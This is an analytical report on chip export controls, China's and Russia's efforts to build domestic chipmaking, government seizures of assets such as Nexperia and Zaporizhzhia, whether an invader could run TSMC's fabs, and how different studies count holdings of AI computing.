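An Ascend 910C uses two dies, so Huawei could make almost a million accelerators a year from about a ninth of SMIC's advanced capacity. Actual output was lower, so either the yield was much lower than this assumes, SMIC used its wafers for other chips, or Huawei ran short of something else. High-bandwidth memory is a strong candidate because American controls also cover it. Domestic production may also have been lower than it looked, since many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC.

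Huawei is still far behind Nvidia, the leading American designer of accelerators. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and will fall to 2.2% in 2027. CFR calculated from the companies' plans that the best American chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

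SMIC is still improving its process. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, July 2026) describes a phone processor with more tightly packed transistors than its predecessors, although it uses power less efficiently than foreign rivals. David Dai of the broker Bernstein believes Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their chips further with the tools they have.

SMIC has nevertheless become very profitable. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* reports that SMIC's fabs ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, up from 68.1% in early 2023, and attributes this mainly to the controls, which stop Chinese designers from going to TSMC. Rapidus, by contrast, has to persuade customers to leave TSMC. Some of SMIC's boom has other causes. The company said that growth came mostly from non-processor chips, which are scarce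 worldwide, and The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand* notes that a one-time gain raised SMIC's profit.

### The machines China still buys

China still buys a great deal from ASML. It accounted for 23% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. ASML's revenue excluding service was about €8.4 billion, so sales to China were worth

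0.23 × €8.4 billion ≈ €1.9 billion

Taipei Times (2025) reported that China's share was 42% a year earlier, but ASML was selling less overall then, so the same calculation puts China's spending at about €2.3 billion. Over the year, China's share of sales almost halved, but its spending fell by only about a sixth. Most of the fall in share came from higher spending elsewhere.

Chinese companies also stocked up before the rules tightened. Their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese fabs now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to machines the country stockpiled this way. SMIC's results are therefore a poor guide to what a state could achieve if it lost access all at once.

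### Chinese tools and the attempt to copy ASML

Chinese toolmakers have increased their share of the domestic market, though estimates differ. James puts it at 35% of Chinese fabs' purchases in 2025, while Bernstein estimates a little over a quarter of sales in 2026, up from less than a tenth in 2021. The government has helped by requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers.

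CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, measured Chinese companies' share of the world market for each type of chipmaking tool. The companies gained the most share in the simpler types.

| Type of tool | Change in Chinese share, 2019 to 2024 | Share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic chip testing | +24 points | 69% |
| Wafer polishing | +8 points | About a tenth |
| Etching and cleaning | +6 points | Almost 9% |
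| Deposition, all kinds | +6 points | 7% |
| Deposition one atomic layer at a time | None | Less than 1% |
| Lithography | Close to none | Very small |

The data come from companies' reported revenue. They miss tools that companies such as Huawei build for their own use, so they could understate China's progress where it is most secretive.

China plans to build about five immersion lithography machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, whereas ASML can build around 130 this year. Chinese fabs have added at least 170 DUV machines since the end of 2023. At 20 a year, domestic makers would need eight and a half years to supply that many. The Chinese machines appear to be about as good as ASML's from the 2000s. The bank UBS compares China's abilities with ASML's in about 2004, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), and Tom's Hardware compares the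 best Chinese immersion machine with a design from 2008.

China has also built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* summarises a Reuters investigation of the project, which Huawei coordinates and which employs former ASML engineers. The team finished the machine in early 2025 using parts from older ASML, Nikon and Canon equipment, some of it bought at auction. The machine produces EUV light but had made no working chips, and its mirrors are less accurate than Zeiss's.

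Forecasts of when these efforts will succeed differ by a decade or more, partly because they refer to different achievements.

| Forecast | Domestic immersion machines | Domestic EUV machines |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government target | None reported | Working chips from the prototype in 2028 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | Fully domestic by 2030 | Pre-commercial by 2030 |
| UBS | High-volume production in 2028 to 2031 | Unlikely before 2036 |
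| AI Futures Project | 7-nanometre chips at commercial scale in 2032 to 2038 | 5-nanometre chips at commercial scale in 2037 to 2044 |

The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, bases its dates on how long the same work took ASML and its partners. The industry took 23 years to get from the first commercial EUV consortium in 1997 to TSMC's 5-nanometre chips in 2020. At that pace, China would reach the same point in 2038 if serious work began in 2015, or in 2044 if it began in 2021. A second method compares the Shenzhen prototype with ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 and 2008. TSMC's production followed 12 to 14 years later, and a similar gap would put Chinese production between 2037 and 2039.

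One company's history is weak evidence for a forecast. China can move faster than ASML did because it knows which approach worked. For example, it can skip xenon, which ASML tried in its light source before settling on tin. But ASML had better partners, including Zeiss for optics and TSMC for testing. The forecast accounts for both differences. The late 2030s seem a more reasonable expectation for EUV in volume than the government's 2028 target, which is only for working chips.

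### Did the controls delay China or speed it up?

On one reading, the controls have held China back by years. TSMC began 7-nanometre production in 2018 and now makes 2-nanometre chips, while SMIC has since worked on variants of 7 nanometres. Without the controls, SMIC could have ordered EUV machines like any other customer.

The other interpretation is that the controls gave Chinese toolmakers the customers they lacked. A toolmaker improves its machines by seeing how they perform in a busy fab, but a fab that can buy from ASML has no reason to risk its wafers on an inferior machine. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to use domestic lithography machines. SMIC has since begun testing one. The memory maker YMTC bought about half of its equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted the company in 2022, and it is now moving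 towards fabs equipped mostly with Chinese tools.

History gives this second reading some support. Britain restricted exports of textile machinery during its industrial revolution, but the technology still spread to the United States and the rest of Europe. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation, while very loose ones are easy to evade. The model shows how controls could backfire, but it cannot establish how large this effect is in China.

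People who make these arguments often have something to gain. ASML's finance chief, whose company would lose sales under tighter rules, says those rules would accelerate Chinese competition. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, published by the Chinese state outlet Global Times, quotes industry observers who call the shift to domestic chips irreversible whatever Washington does, which would make the controls pointless. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, takes a middle position in Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’*, saying that losing access would give China "a lot more motivation" but that China would still have a very long way to go.

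The effect of the controls on China is hard to measure because there is no similar country without controls to compare it with. China had also made chip equipment a national priority in 2015, years before the main controls, so some of the growth since then would have happened anyway. CSET's figures do not settle the question either, because Chinese companies gained least in lithography tools, which are strictly controlled but also the hardest to make.

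Comparisons within China would be more informative. YMTC has been on the Entity List since 2022, while another memory maker, CXMT, was not on it when Congress took up the MATCH Act. If YMTC switched to Chinese tools much faster than CXMT, that would be good evidence that the controls caused the switch. If a government relaxed its controls and fabs went straight back to ASML, that would show that domestic machines had survived only because of the controls. The strongest evidence for lithography would be a fab making 7-nanometre chips in volume, at a good yield, on Chinese immersion machines.

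Export controls have deprived China of many advanced chips during the AI boom, but they have probably helped Chinese makers of etching and deposition tools. In lithography, the controls have so far slowed China's progress much more than they may have sped it up. That could change in the 2030s, when a domestic EUV machine might permanently end China's dependence on ASML.

### Russia's chips

Russia also had money and scientists, but very little demand for chips. When it invaded Ukraine in 2022, it bought less than 0.1% of the world's chips, according to the American chip industry's trade association, whereas China buys roughly a third.

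Russia had already tried to buy a fab second-hand. In 2008 a state bank lent the company Angstrem-T €815 million for a plant near Moscow that would use machines from AMD's site in Dresden. Abu Dhabi bought the newer operations at that site a year later. Angstrem-T's machines spent years in storage, the United States imposed sanctions on the company in 2016, and it went bankrupt without ever mass-producing chips.

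TSMC made Russia's most advanced processors, Baikal and Elbrus, until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and Taiwan joined the sanctions. Russia's best chipmaker, Mikron, works mainly at 90 nanometres and above. That year the government drafted a plan to spend about ₽3.2 trillion (then some $38 billion) by 2030 and to reach 28 nanometres. The planned sum is four-fifths the size of China's third Big Fund, but a draft plan is much weaker evidence of spending than a fund that has raised its capital. By 2024 Russian engineers had built a lithography machine that prints 350-nanometre features, the state of the art in the mid-1990s.

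Market size probably explains part of the difference from China. A Russian toolmaker has few fabs where it can test a machine and few buyers to share the cost of designing it. But Russia is also at war, its banks are under sanctions and many of its engineers have emigrated, so its failure cannot be blamed on the small market alone.

Russia has been more successful at buying finished chips than at buying the equipment to make them. Traders in China, Turkey and elsewhere have kept supplying Western chips at higher prices. A chip fits in an envelope, whereas a lithography machine fills several lorries and needs the maker's engineers to install it. A state barred from buying chipmaking equipment may therefore still get some chips long after the ban.

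### Russia's turbines

Russia installed four large Siemens gas turbines in Crimea despite EU sanctions. A state company, Technopromexport, had ordered them in 2015 for a planned power station at Taman, in southern Russia. Both the sanctions and the contract prohibited their use in Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014. In 2017 Siemens announced that all four had been moved there. It sued for their return and lost in the Russian courts. By 2019 the turbines were running in two new plants with a combined output of about 940 MW.

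Russia could operate the turbines because the Russian manufacturer Power Machines already knew the design, having made an earlier version under licence from Siemens since the 1990s. Operating a new EUV machine would be much harder, because nobody in Russia has ever run one. Russia also lost access to further equipment. Siemens stopped supplying power equipment to Russian state companies under existing contracts, and its successor, Siemens Energy, left the country after the invasion of Ukraine.

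A domestic replacement took far longer. Russia began work on a 110 MW turbine in the early 1990s, with a Ukrainian company as the main partner. The first units were unreliable, and Reuters reported that an improved version broke apart during a test in December 2017. The first production model of that version, the GTD-110M, entered service only in 2024. Its output is about a fifth of that of the largest Western turbines, and a 1 GW site would need ten GTD-110Ms. Power Machines has since developed a 170 MW turbine based on the Siemens design.

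Russia's turbine programme is still well ahead of its chip programme. It began with factories, licensed know-how and a large fleet of gas plants that needed new turbines. It could also accept designs decades behind the best, because an old turbine produces the same electricity with more fuel, whereas a 350-nanometre lithography machine cannot make an AI accelerator.

### China's restrictions on metals

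China has used similar controls on gallium, germanium and rare earths against countries that restrict its access to chips. It refines most of the world's supply of these materials. Rare earths are a group of metals used in strong magnets, lasers and heat-resistant coatings. In November 2025, China suspended some of the controls as part of a trade truce with the United States.

| Date | Rule | Under the truce |
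|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | Kept |
| December 2024 | Ban on selling them to the United States | Suspended until 27 November 2026 |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets made with them | Kept |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more, and for foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 November 2026 |

The October rule closely copied the American content rule. It would have covered some foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. The original terms of both suspensions ended in November 2026, so buyers who rely on them depend on Beijing to renew them.

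China's export restrictions raised prices sharply elsewhere. Germanium cost just over $1,000 a kilogram at the start of 2023 and almost $5,000 by September 2025. The price of yttrium, a rare earth, rose more than fortyfold in Europe during 2025 but only slightly in China. That gap is good evidence that export licences caused the increase, because a worldwide shortage would have raised the price in China too.

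Shortages did more damage than high prices, as Akimitsu would predict for inputs that make up so little of a product's cost. Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets were 74% lower in May 2025 than a year earlier, and Ford stopped a car plant in Chicago for a week because it had run out of them. When China announced the October rules, ASML's finance chief said the company had the materials it needed for the next couple of months, according to The Edge Singapore. Such stocks protect a manufacturer only from a short interruption. Turbine makers are also exposed, because they need yttrium.

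Some metal still reached American buyers through other countries. After China banned sales of antimony, gallium and germanium to the United States, American imports of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico jumped. Neither country mines much antimony, so traders were most likely sending Chinese metal through them.

Governments have also started to pay for new sources. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. In October 2025 the United States, Japan and Australia backed a plan that could supply about a tenth of the world's gallium demand by recovering the metal at an alumina refinery in Western Australia. Akimitsu found that, for minerals with known reserves, supply is least concentrated in the ground and most concentrated at the refinery, so states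 usually lack refining capacity, which they can pay to build.

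## Attempts to take control without the owner's consent

Some governments have taken control of a chip company or a power plant over its owner's objections. The Netherlands did so in September 2025 with Nexperia, the Chinese-owned company that Britain had ordered to sell most of Newport Wafer Fab. Nexperia makes transistors, diodes and other simple parts for cars and electronics, not AI accelerators. It produces more than 110 billion parts a year and had annual revenue of $2.06 billion before the dispute, according to IO+'s *Dutch cabinet seizes Nexperia over technological security fears*. The case is still relevant to AI hardware because production of both crosses borders, and the dispute is unusually well documented in public.

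### Why the Dutch government stepped in

The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion). In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on its Entity List. Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025) reports, citing court papers, that in June 2025 American officials warned the Netherlands that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, remained Nexperia's chief executive. At the end of September the United States extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm, including Nexperia.

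The Dutch government made a different complaint in its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), accusing Zhang of improperly moving assets, money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity. According to court documents cited in Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*, Zhang pressed Nexperia to order $200 million of wafers from a Chinese company he had founded, although Nexperia needed only $70 million to $80 million worth. The blog also cites a report in the newspaper NRC that he planned to close a research centre in Munich, move wafer production to China and dismiss 40% of the European staff.

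Wingtech disputes this account. Its lawyers told the court that Zhang was a successful businessman steering Nexperia through geopolitical trouble, and that the government's move had surprised Wingtech, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. The economy minister, Vincent Karremans, denied acting under American pressure. The June warning nevertheless gave the Dutch a strong reason to want Zhang removed, regardless of his conduct.

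### An order and a court case

On 30 September Karremans invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that Nexperia could make no changes to its assets, intellectual property, activities or staff for one year. Karremans told parliament, in a letter published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, that normal production and exports had to continue. The government had therefore given itself a veto over Nexperia's decisions, but it had not taken any shares or sent anyone to run the plants.

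The next day, three of Nexperia's directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles disputes within companies. During October the court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote, and transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator. The administrator votes with the shares, but Wingtech's holding company still owns them. According to the court's account, Rechtspraak's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, this was not an expropriation.

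The government says it played no part in the court case. But in its appeal to the Dutch Supreme Court, Wingtech objected to the state's role and complained that the judges had ruled in a single day without hearing its side, Just Auto reports. The court's measures mattered more than the minister's order because they lasted much longer.

### China blocks the exports

About 70% of Nexperia's chips started out in European fabs, but plants in China packaged and shipped them. From 4 October, China barred exports from Nexperia's factory in Guangdong province. The Dutch order could bind the company's headquarters in Nijmegen, but it could not override the export ban.

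Within weeks, some European carmakers had only a few days' supply left, according to their industry association. Honda had to stop making some models, and Mercedes-Benz searched for other suppliers. The missing parts were cheap, but as with Akimitsu's gallium, manufacturers could not finish their products without them.

Meanwhile, Nexperia's Chinese and Dutch operations split. The Chinese division told its employees that they could disregard instructions from the Netherlands, and it began selling only within China and in yuan. On 26 October the Dutch side stopped sending it wafers, saying that local managers had not paid as agreed. For a time Nexperia's European fabs were cut off from most of their packaging plants, and the largest of those plants did not receive its usual wafers.

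The governments settled their part of the dispute fairly quickly. China began to exempt some exports after Xi Jinping met Donald Trump, and the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, after 50 days, but the dispute within Nexperia continued. A week later, the company publicly appealed to its Chinese units to talk and said that customers faced imminent production halts, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia urges dialogue with Chinese units* (2025).

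### Two companies in place of one

In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber found valid reasons to doubt whether Zhang had run Nexperia properly and ordered a formal investigation. It has not yet ruled on whether there was mismanagement. It kept all its measures in place, saying that Nexperia needed calm to repair its supply chain.

By then, each half of Nexperia was replacing what the other had supplied. In March, Reuters (2026) reported that Nexperia China had begun making chips on 12-inch wafers, a size the Dutch company cannot produce in Europe. A month later, the Chinese unit expected to get all its wafers from domestic suppliers by the second half of the year, according to van Gerven (2026) in *Nexperia China shifts to full local chip production amid geopolitical split*.

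The Dutch half removed five Chinese companies from its accounts because of a "loss of actual control", as Nexperia (2026) put it. It is adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia ziet omzet verder groeien na breuk met Chinese tak* gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $389 million. Before the split, the whole group earned about $515 million in an average quarter, so the Dutch half has reached

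389 / 515 ≈ 76%

of the old level. Strong demand for chips in 2026 helped, and the remaining quarter includes sales that now belong to the Chinese half. Even so, this is a quick recovery for a company that lost its main packaging plant.

Wingtech has fared worse. Its revenue fell by 93% in the first nine months of 2026, and it lost 623 million yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Some of the fall in revenue probably comes from the sale of its phone-assembly business in 2025. Wingtech is suing in the Chinese city of Dongguan for 8 billion yuan and to regain control of Nexperia, and a court there has frozen 2.14 billion yuan of assets. It has also begun arbitration against the Netherlands for up to $8 billion. Nexperia is suing Wingtech for $2 billion.

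On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber gave the officials it had appointed permission to ask investors whether they would take a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. It also ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports both sides' positions. Wingtech says the officials want it to keep the Chinese companies while outsiders take control of everything else. It calls this expropriation driven by discrimination against Chinese investors. The officials deny preparing a majority sale or trying to divide the company. They argue that returning control to Wingtech would endanger Nexperia because of export controls in several countries.

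Wingtech faces fines of up to €300 million if it disobeys the ruling. It plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China. The ruling may well have no practical effect on the plants there, since the Dutch court has not been able to get even their accounts released. In October, Nexperia was still asking its Chinese subsidiaries for financial data, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026).

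The intervention kept Nexperia's European fabs, and at least the legal right to its patents, out of Zhang's control. It also removed the chief executive whom American officials had objected to. But it did not secure the Chinese plants, and it caused the kind of shortage that the Goods Availability Act is meant to prevent. Karremans told parliament that his only alternatives were emergency powers or nationalisation. If Zhang was about to move production to China, Europe might have suffered a slower but more lasting loss without the intervention, though nobody can check this because the plan never went ahead.

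### Russian energy companies in Germany

Germany took over two Russian energy businesses in 2022 with much less disruption. One was Gazprom Germania, a subsidiary of Russia's state gas company. The subsidiary supplied German customers and owned the country's largest gas storage facility. In April, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Gazprom tried to hand it to a little-known Russian firm. The German government responded by placing the subsidiary under a trusteeship, which let the energy regulator vote Gazprom's shares while Gazprom still owned them.

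Russia retaliated in May by cutting off the company's gas. Germany paid for replacement gas at that summer's very high prices with loans from its development bank, KfW. The gas store had been nearly empty when the trusteeship began but was more than 90% full by mid-November. That month the government nationalised the company, and the European Commission later approved a capital injection of €6.3 billion. The company, renamed SEFE, agreed in 2023 to buy about 10 billion cubic metres of gas a year from Equinor, the Norwegian state-controlled producer.

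The other business was Rosneft Deutschland, owned by Russia's largest oil company, which held about 12% of German refining capacity. Germany put the business under trusteeship in September 2022 and repeatedly renewed the trusteeship without expropriating Rosneft. Its refinery at Schwedt had depended on a pipeline from Russia. When Germany stopped buying Russian oil, the refinery ran well below capacity for a time, then got more of its crude through the ports of Rostock and Gdańsk and from Kazakhstan.

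Germany succeeded in taking control of Rosneft's German subsidiary, but still needed American permission to keep it running normally. The United States imposed sanctions on Rosneft in October 2025, which could have driven away the subsidiary's banks and customers, so the US Treasury had to issue a licence allowing them to keep dealing with it.

Russia has also seized working power plants. In April 2023 it took over the management of Unipro, a subsidiary of the German utility Uniper. Unipro had five power stations with a total capacity of about 11 GW. Their staff, fuel and customers were all in Russia, and the stations kept running.

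### Zaporizhzhia

Russian troops captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in southern Ukraine in March 2022. The plant is the largest in Europe, with six reactors and almost 6 GW of capacity, and before the war it produced about a fifth of Ukraine's electricity. Ukrainian operators kept running it under occupation. Fighting repeatedly cut the power lines, and in September the operators shut down the last working reactor.

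Russia already had much of the knowledge needed to run Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant when it seized it. The reactors are a Soviet design, and Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, builds and runs similar ones. The bigger obstacles were that the plant was connected mainly to Ukraine's grid, stood near the front line and lost many of its roughly 11,000 employees. In June 2023, the destruction of the Kakhovka dam also drained the reservoir that supplied its cooling water. By the end of 2025, none of the reactors had returned to commercial operation. The plant was instead consuming electricity, because even a reactor that has been off for years needs power to cool its fuel.

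### Why some seized assets kept working

The table adds the Siemens turbines that Russia moved to Crimea, because Russia put them to use against the maker's wishes.

| Asset | Taken by | What the new controller needed from others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nexperia | Netherlands | Packaging plants in China | Split in two, with partial recovery after a year |
| Gazprom Germania | Germany | Gas | Kept operating, at great expense |
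| Rosneft Deutschland | Germany | Crude oil and an American licence | Kept operating, for a time below capacity |
| Unipro | Russia | Little, apart from some foreign parts | Kept operating |
| Siemens turbines | Russia | Parts for a familiar design | Running by 2019 |
| Zaporizhzhia | Russia | Safe power lines, cooling water and staff | Shut down after six months |

Germany lost fuel in 2022, but it could buy the same fuel from other countries. Nexperia lost factories, which it can replace only by building or hiring others. The Dutch also controlled only part of a production process, whereas Unipro's power stations stood entirely inside Russia.

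Taking control depends on staff as much as on supplies. The employees in Germany and at Unipro in Russia had no reason to leave. Nexperia's Chinese managers sided with the owner and kept control of the plants. At Zaporizhzhia, some people stayed at work under armed guard, so an occupier can sometimes force staff to cooperate, but it may not get as much cooperation as it needs.

Six cases are too few to separate these causes, and the political circumstances differed in each. Germany acted against Russian companies during an energy emergency, with its allies' support, while Russia was at war with Ukraine. Wingtech had the Chinese government's support. Zaporizhzhia is the closest parallel to an invasion of Taiwan because it is the only case in which an army captured a working plant, but reactors and chip factories fail for different reasons.

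### Could an invader run TSMC's fabs?

China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. If it did, it would capture most of the world's leading-edge fabs. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would make the fabs inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Liu had a strong interest in discouraging an attack, and some of his premises are better supported than others.

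The fabs certainly depend on ASML for service and parts, but the EUV machines would not all stop on the day its engineers left. An occupier could also strip some of them to repair others. Suppose TSMC had 100 EUV machines in Taiwan (an invented figure) and China used half for parts. At ten machines for every 20,000 wafers a month, the other 50 could still handle

50 / 10 × 20,000 = 100,000 wafers a month

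if everything else worked. This would be a huge gain for China, but it would probably not last, because the same parts wear out in every machine. Tin from the light source, for example, gradually dirties the mirror closest to it. No fab has ever lost all support for its EUV machines, so nobody knows whether production would last for weeks or for many months.

Remote disabling would shorten that period. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could disable the machines remotely, and that ASML had assured Dutch officials of this. The report relied on unnamed sources, and neither company has explained how the mechanism works. An invader might cut the network connection before anyone used the mechanism. Chinese engineers might also find a way around a software lock, given time, though they would find it much harder to replace a damaged mirror.

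Materials are a stronger constraint. Japanese companies make most of the world's advanced photoresist, which expires, so a stockpile would not last for years. In 2019 a single bad batch of photoresist forced TSMC to scrap so many wafers that it expected to lose about $550 million in revenue, even though the company was experienced and its suppliers were trying to help. Energy would be a problem at first, since Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy and stores only about 11 days' supply of natural gas. But an occupier that controlled the ports could restore imports, and China could send its own fuel.

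Losing foreign software and customers may hamper an occupied TSMC less than people assume. Apple and Nvidia would presumably stop sending it designs, but Huawei has its own designs and would welcome the capacity. The process recipes would already be at the fabs, unless someone erased them.

The engineers who know how to use those recipes might flee, refuse to work or work badly. Zaporizhzhia suggests that not everyone would refuse. But an unwilling employee has more opportunities for sabotage in a chip factory than in a power station, because a small wrong setting in one of hundreds of steps can ruin wafers weeks before anyone tests them. China could bring in its own people, some of whom have worked at TSMC. SMIC's co-chief executive, Liang Mong-song, once led research there. But SMIC's staff have never run EUV machines in volume production.

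Sabotage could stop the fabs even sooner. In 2021 the scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in *Parameters*, a US Army journal, that Taiwan should threaten to destroy TSMC's plants to deter an invasion. Robert O'Brien, a former American national security adviser, said in 2023 that the United States would never let the factories fall into Chinese hands. Taiwan's defence minister at the time, Chiu Kuo-cheng, rejected the idea of blowing them up. Sabotage might not require explosives, since in 2018 a computer virus on one newly installed machine spread through several of TSMC's fabs and disrupted them for days.

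An invader could not count on restarting TSMC's factories as quickly as TSMC does after accidents. After a powerful earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its machines working again within ten hours, but it had its own staff, full stocks of parts and suppliers eager to help, and an invader would have none of these.

The evidence makes it very likely that an invasion would stop leading-edge production within months and keep it stopped for years. Equipment wear, spoiled materials or missing engineers would each be enough to stop it, so this conclusion does not depend on the reported kill switch. If TSMC's older fabs survived the fighting, China could plausibly get many of them working again, because Chinese companies already run similar plants with a growing share of domestic tools.

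### Stopping the fabs as an aim in itself

An attacker might gain from seizing chip factories even if they never made another chip. Russia has got no useful electricity from the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, but it has deprived Ukraine of almost 6 GW of generating capacity. Similarly, China could hope that ending TSMC's production in Taiwan would hurt the United States more than it hurt China.

The forecast that Huawei's production capacity will be 2.2% of Nvidia's in 2027 gives an idea of the effect. If Nvidia lost 90% of its output (an invented figure) and Huawei lost nothing, the proportion would become

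2.2 / (100 − 90) = 22%

The gap between the two companies' new production would be a tenth as large, even though Huawei would not have made any more accelerators. Export controls make this outcome more attractive to China, as the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in 2022. If China can buy fewer of TSMC's advanced chips, it loses less when nobody can buy them.

The calculation leaves out the accelerators that American companies have already installed, which would keep working for years, and the other damage a war would do to China. In 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cut China's economic output by 16.7% in the first year and America's by 6.7%, counting blocked trade and financial turmoil as well as lost chips. No government would sensibly accept such a loss just to slow down a rival's data centres. But if China's leaders decided to invade for other reasons,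 McKinney and Harris's threat of ruined fabs might do little to deter them. New fabs in Arizona and Japan reduce what an attacker could gain by halting Taiwan's production, because they would still be making advanced chips.

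## Counts of who holds AI computing

Most states that want computing for AI buy finished accelerators and install them in data centres, rather than building or seizing fabs. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the American think tank CNAS, lists 185 national AI projects, 59% of which are for infrastructure such as data centres or access to accelerators. Several research groups have tried to count who now holds the world's AI computing. Their results for the same country can differ enormously, mostly because they count different things.

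### Location, owner, operator and chip designer

A data centre can stand in one country, belong to a company from another and run on chips designed in a third. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), therefore ask how much AI computing is on a country's territory and which countries the data centres' owners and chip suppliers come from. A state also needs to know who operates and uses the machines, since owners often rent them out.

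Who holds the computing in a recent Saudi deal depends on how holding is defined. In October 2026 Humain, an AI company that belongs to Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, agreed with Nvidia to develop up to 84 MW of computing with about 27,000 accelerators, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). An unnamed American client is to use 50 MW, which leaves 34 MW for Humain's own cloud service.

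| Question | Saudi share of the 84 MW |
|---|---|
| Where will the machines stand? | 100% |
| Who will own them? | 100%, if Humain buys all the chips itself |
| Whose service will they support? | 34 / 84 ≈ 40% |
| Who designed the chips? | 0% |

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu studied nine public cloud companies that together have about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 cloud regions, which are groups of large, connected data centres, and that 132 of these had AI accelerators. The 132 were in only 33 countries, 24 of which had the infrastructure to train AI models. This census is good evidence of how many countries have no AI cloud. It is much weaker evidence of how much AI computing each country has, because it counts a region with a thousand accelerators the same as one with a hundred thousand, and it leaves out machines that companies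 and governments keep for themselves.

### Where the machines stand

Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *GPU Clusters*, measured the quantity of AI computing by collecting public reports of large clusters, groups of AI chips wired together to work on one task. In May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the total performance of these clusters and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI, which publishes the data. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's total cluster performance. Pilz and colleagues believe the shares are broadly representative, but Chinese operators disclose little, and staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound.

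A newer count, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records and data on domestic production. It estimates that 72% of the AI computing sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, and about 18% in all other countries combined. The two counts use methods with different weaknesses but give nearly the same American share, so that figure is fairly solid. China's share is less certain, partly because smugglers falsify customs records.

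*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), puts the European Union's share of AI computing power below 5%. According to the report, Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic.

They attribute much of the difference between countries to speed. A typical large project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. Some of these estimates are based on announced schedules, which may slip, and the UAE estimate does not account for the war described below.

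### Who owns the machines and who uses them

Epoch AI also counts chips by owner. It starts from the chip designers' sales and divides them among buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Because some chips are much more powerful than others, it converts them all into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia accelerator from 2022:

H = Σ nᵢ × (fᵢ / f_H100)

Here nᵢ is the number of chips of one type, fᵢ is the number of operations a second that type can perform, and f_H100 is that speed for an H100. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a million of Google's newest chips in the dataset, each 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100s. The measure ignores memory and software, so it can overrate chips that are slower in practice than their specifications suggest.

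Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had a quarter, equivalent to about 5 million H100 chips. Chinese companies together had just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

The data have no category for governments or sovereign wealth funds, but they do set a ceiling on what these can own outside China:

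100 − 71 − 5 = 24%

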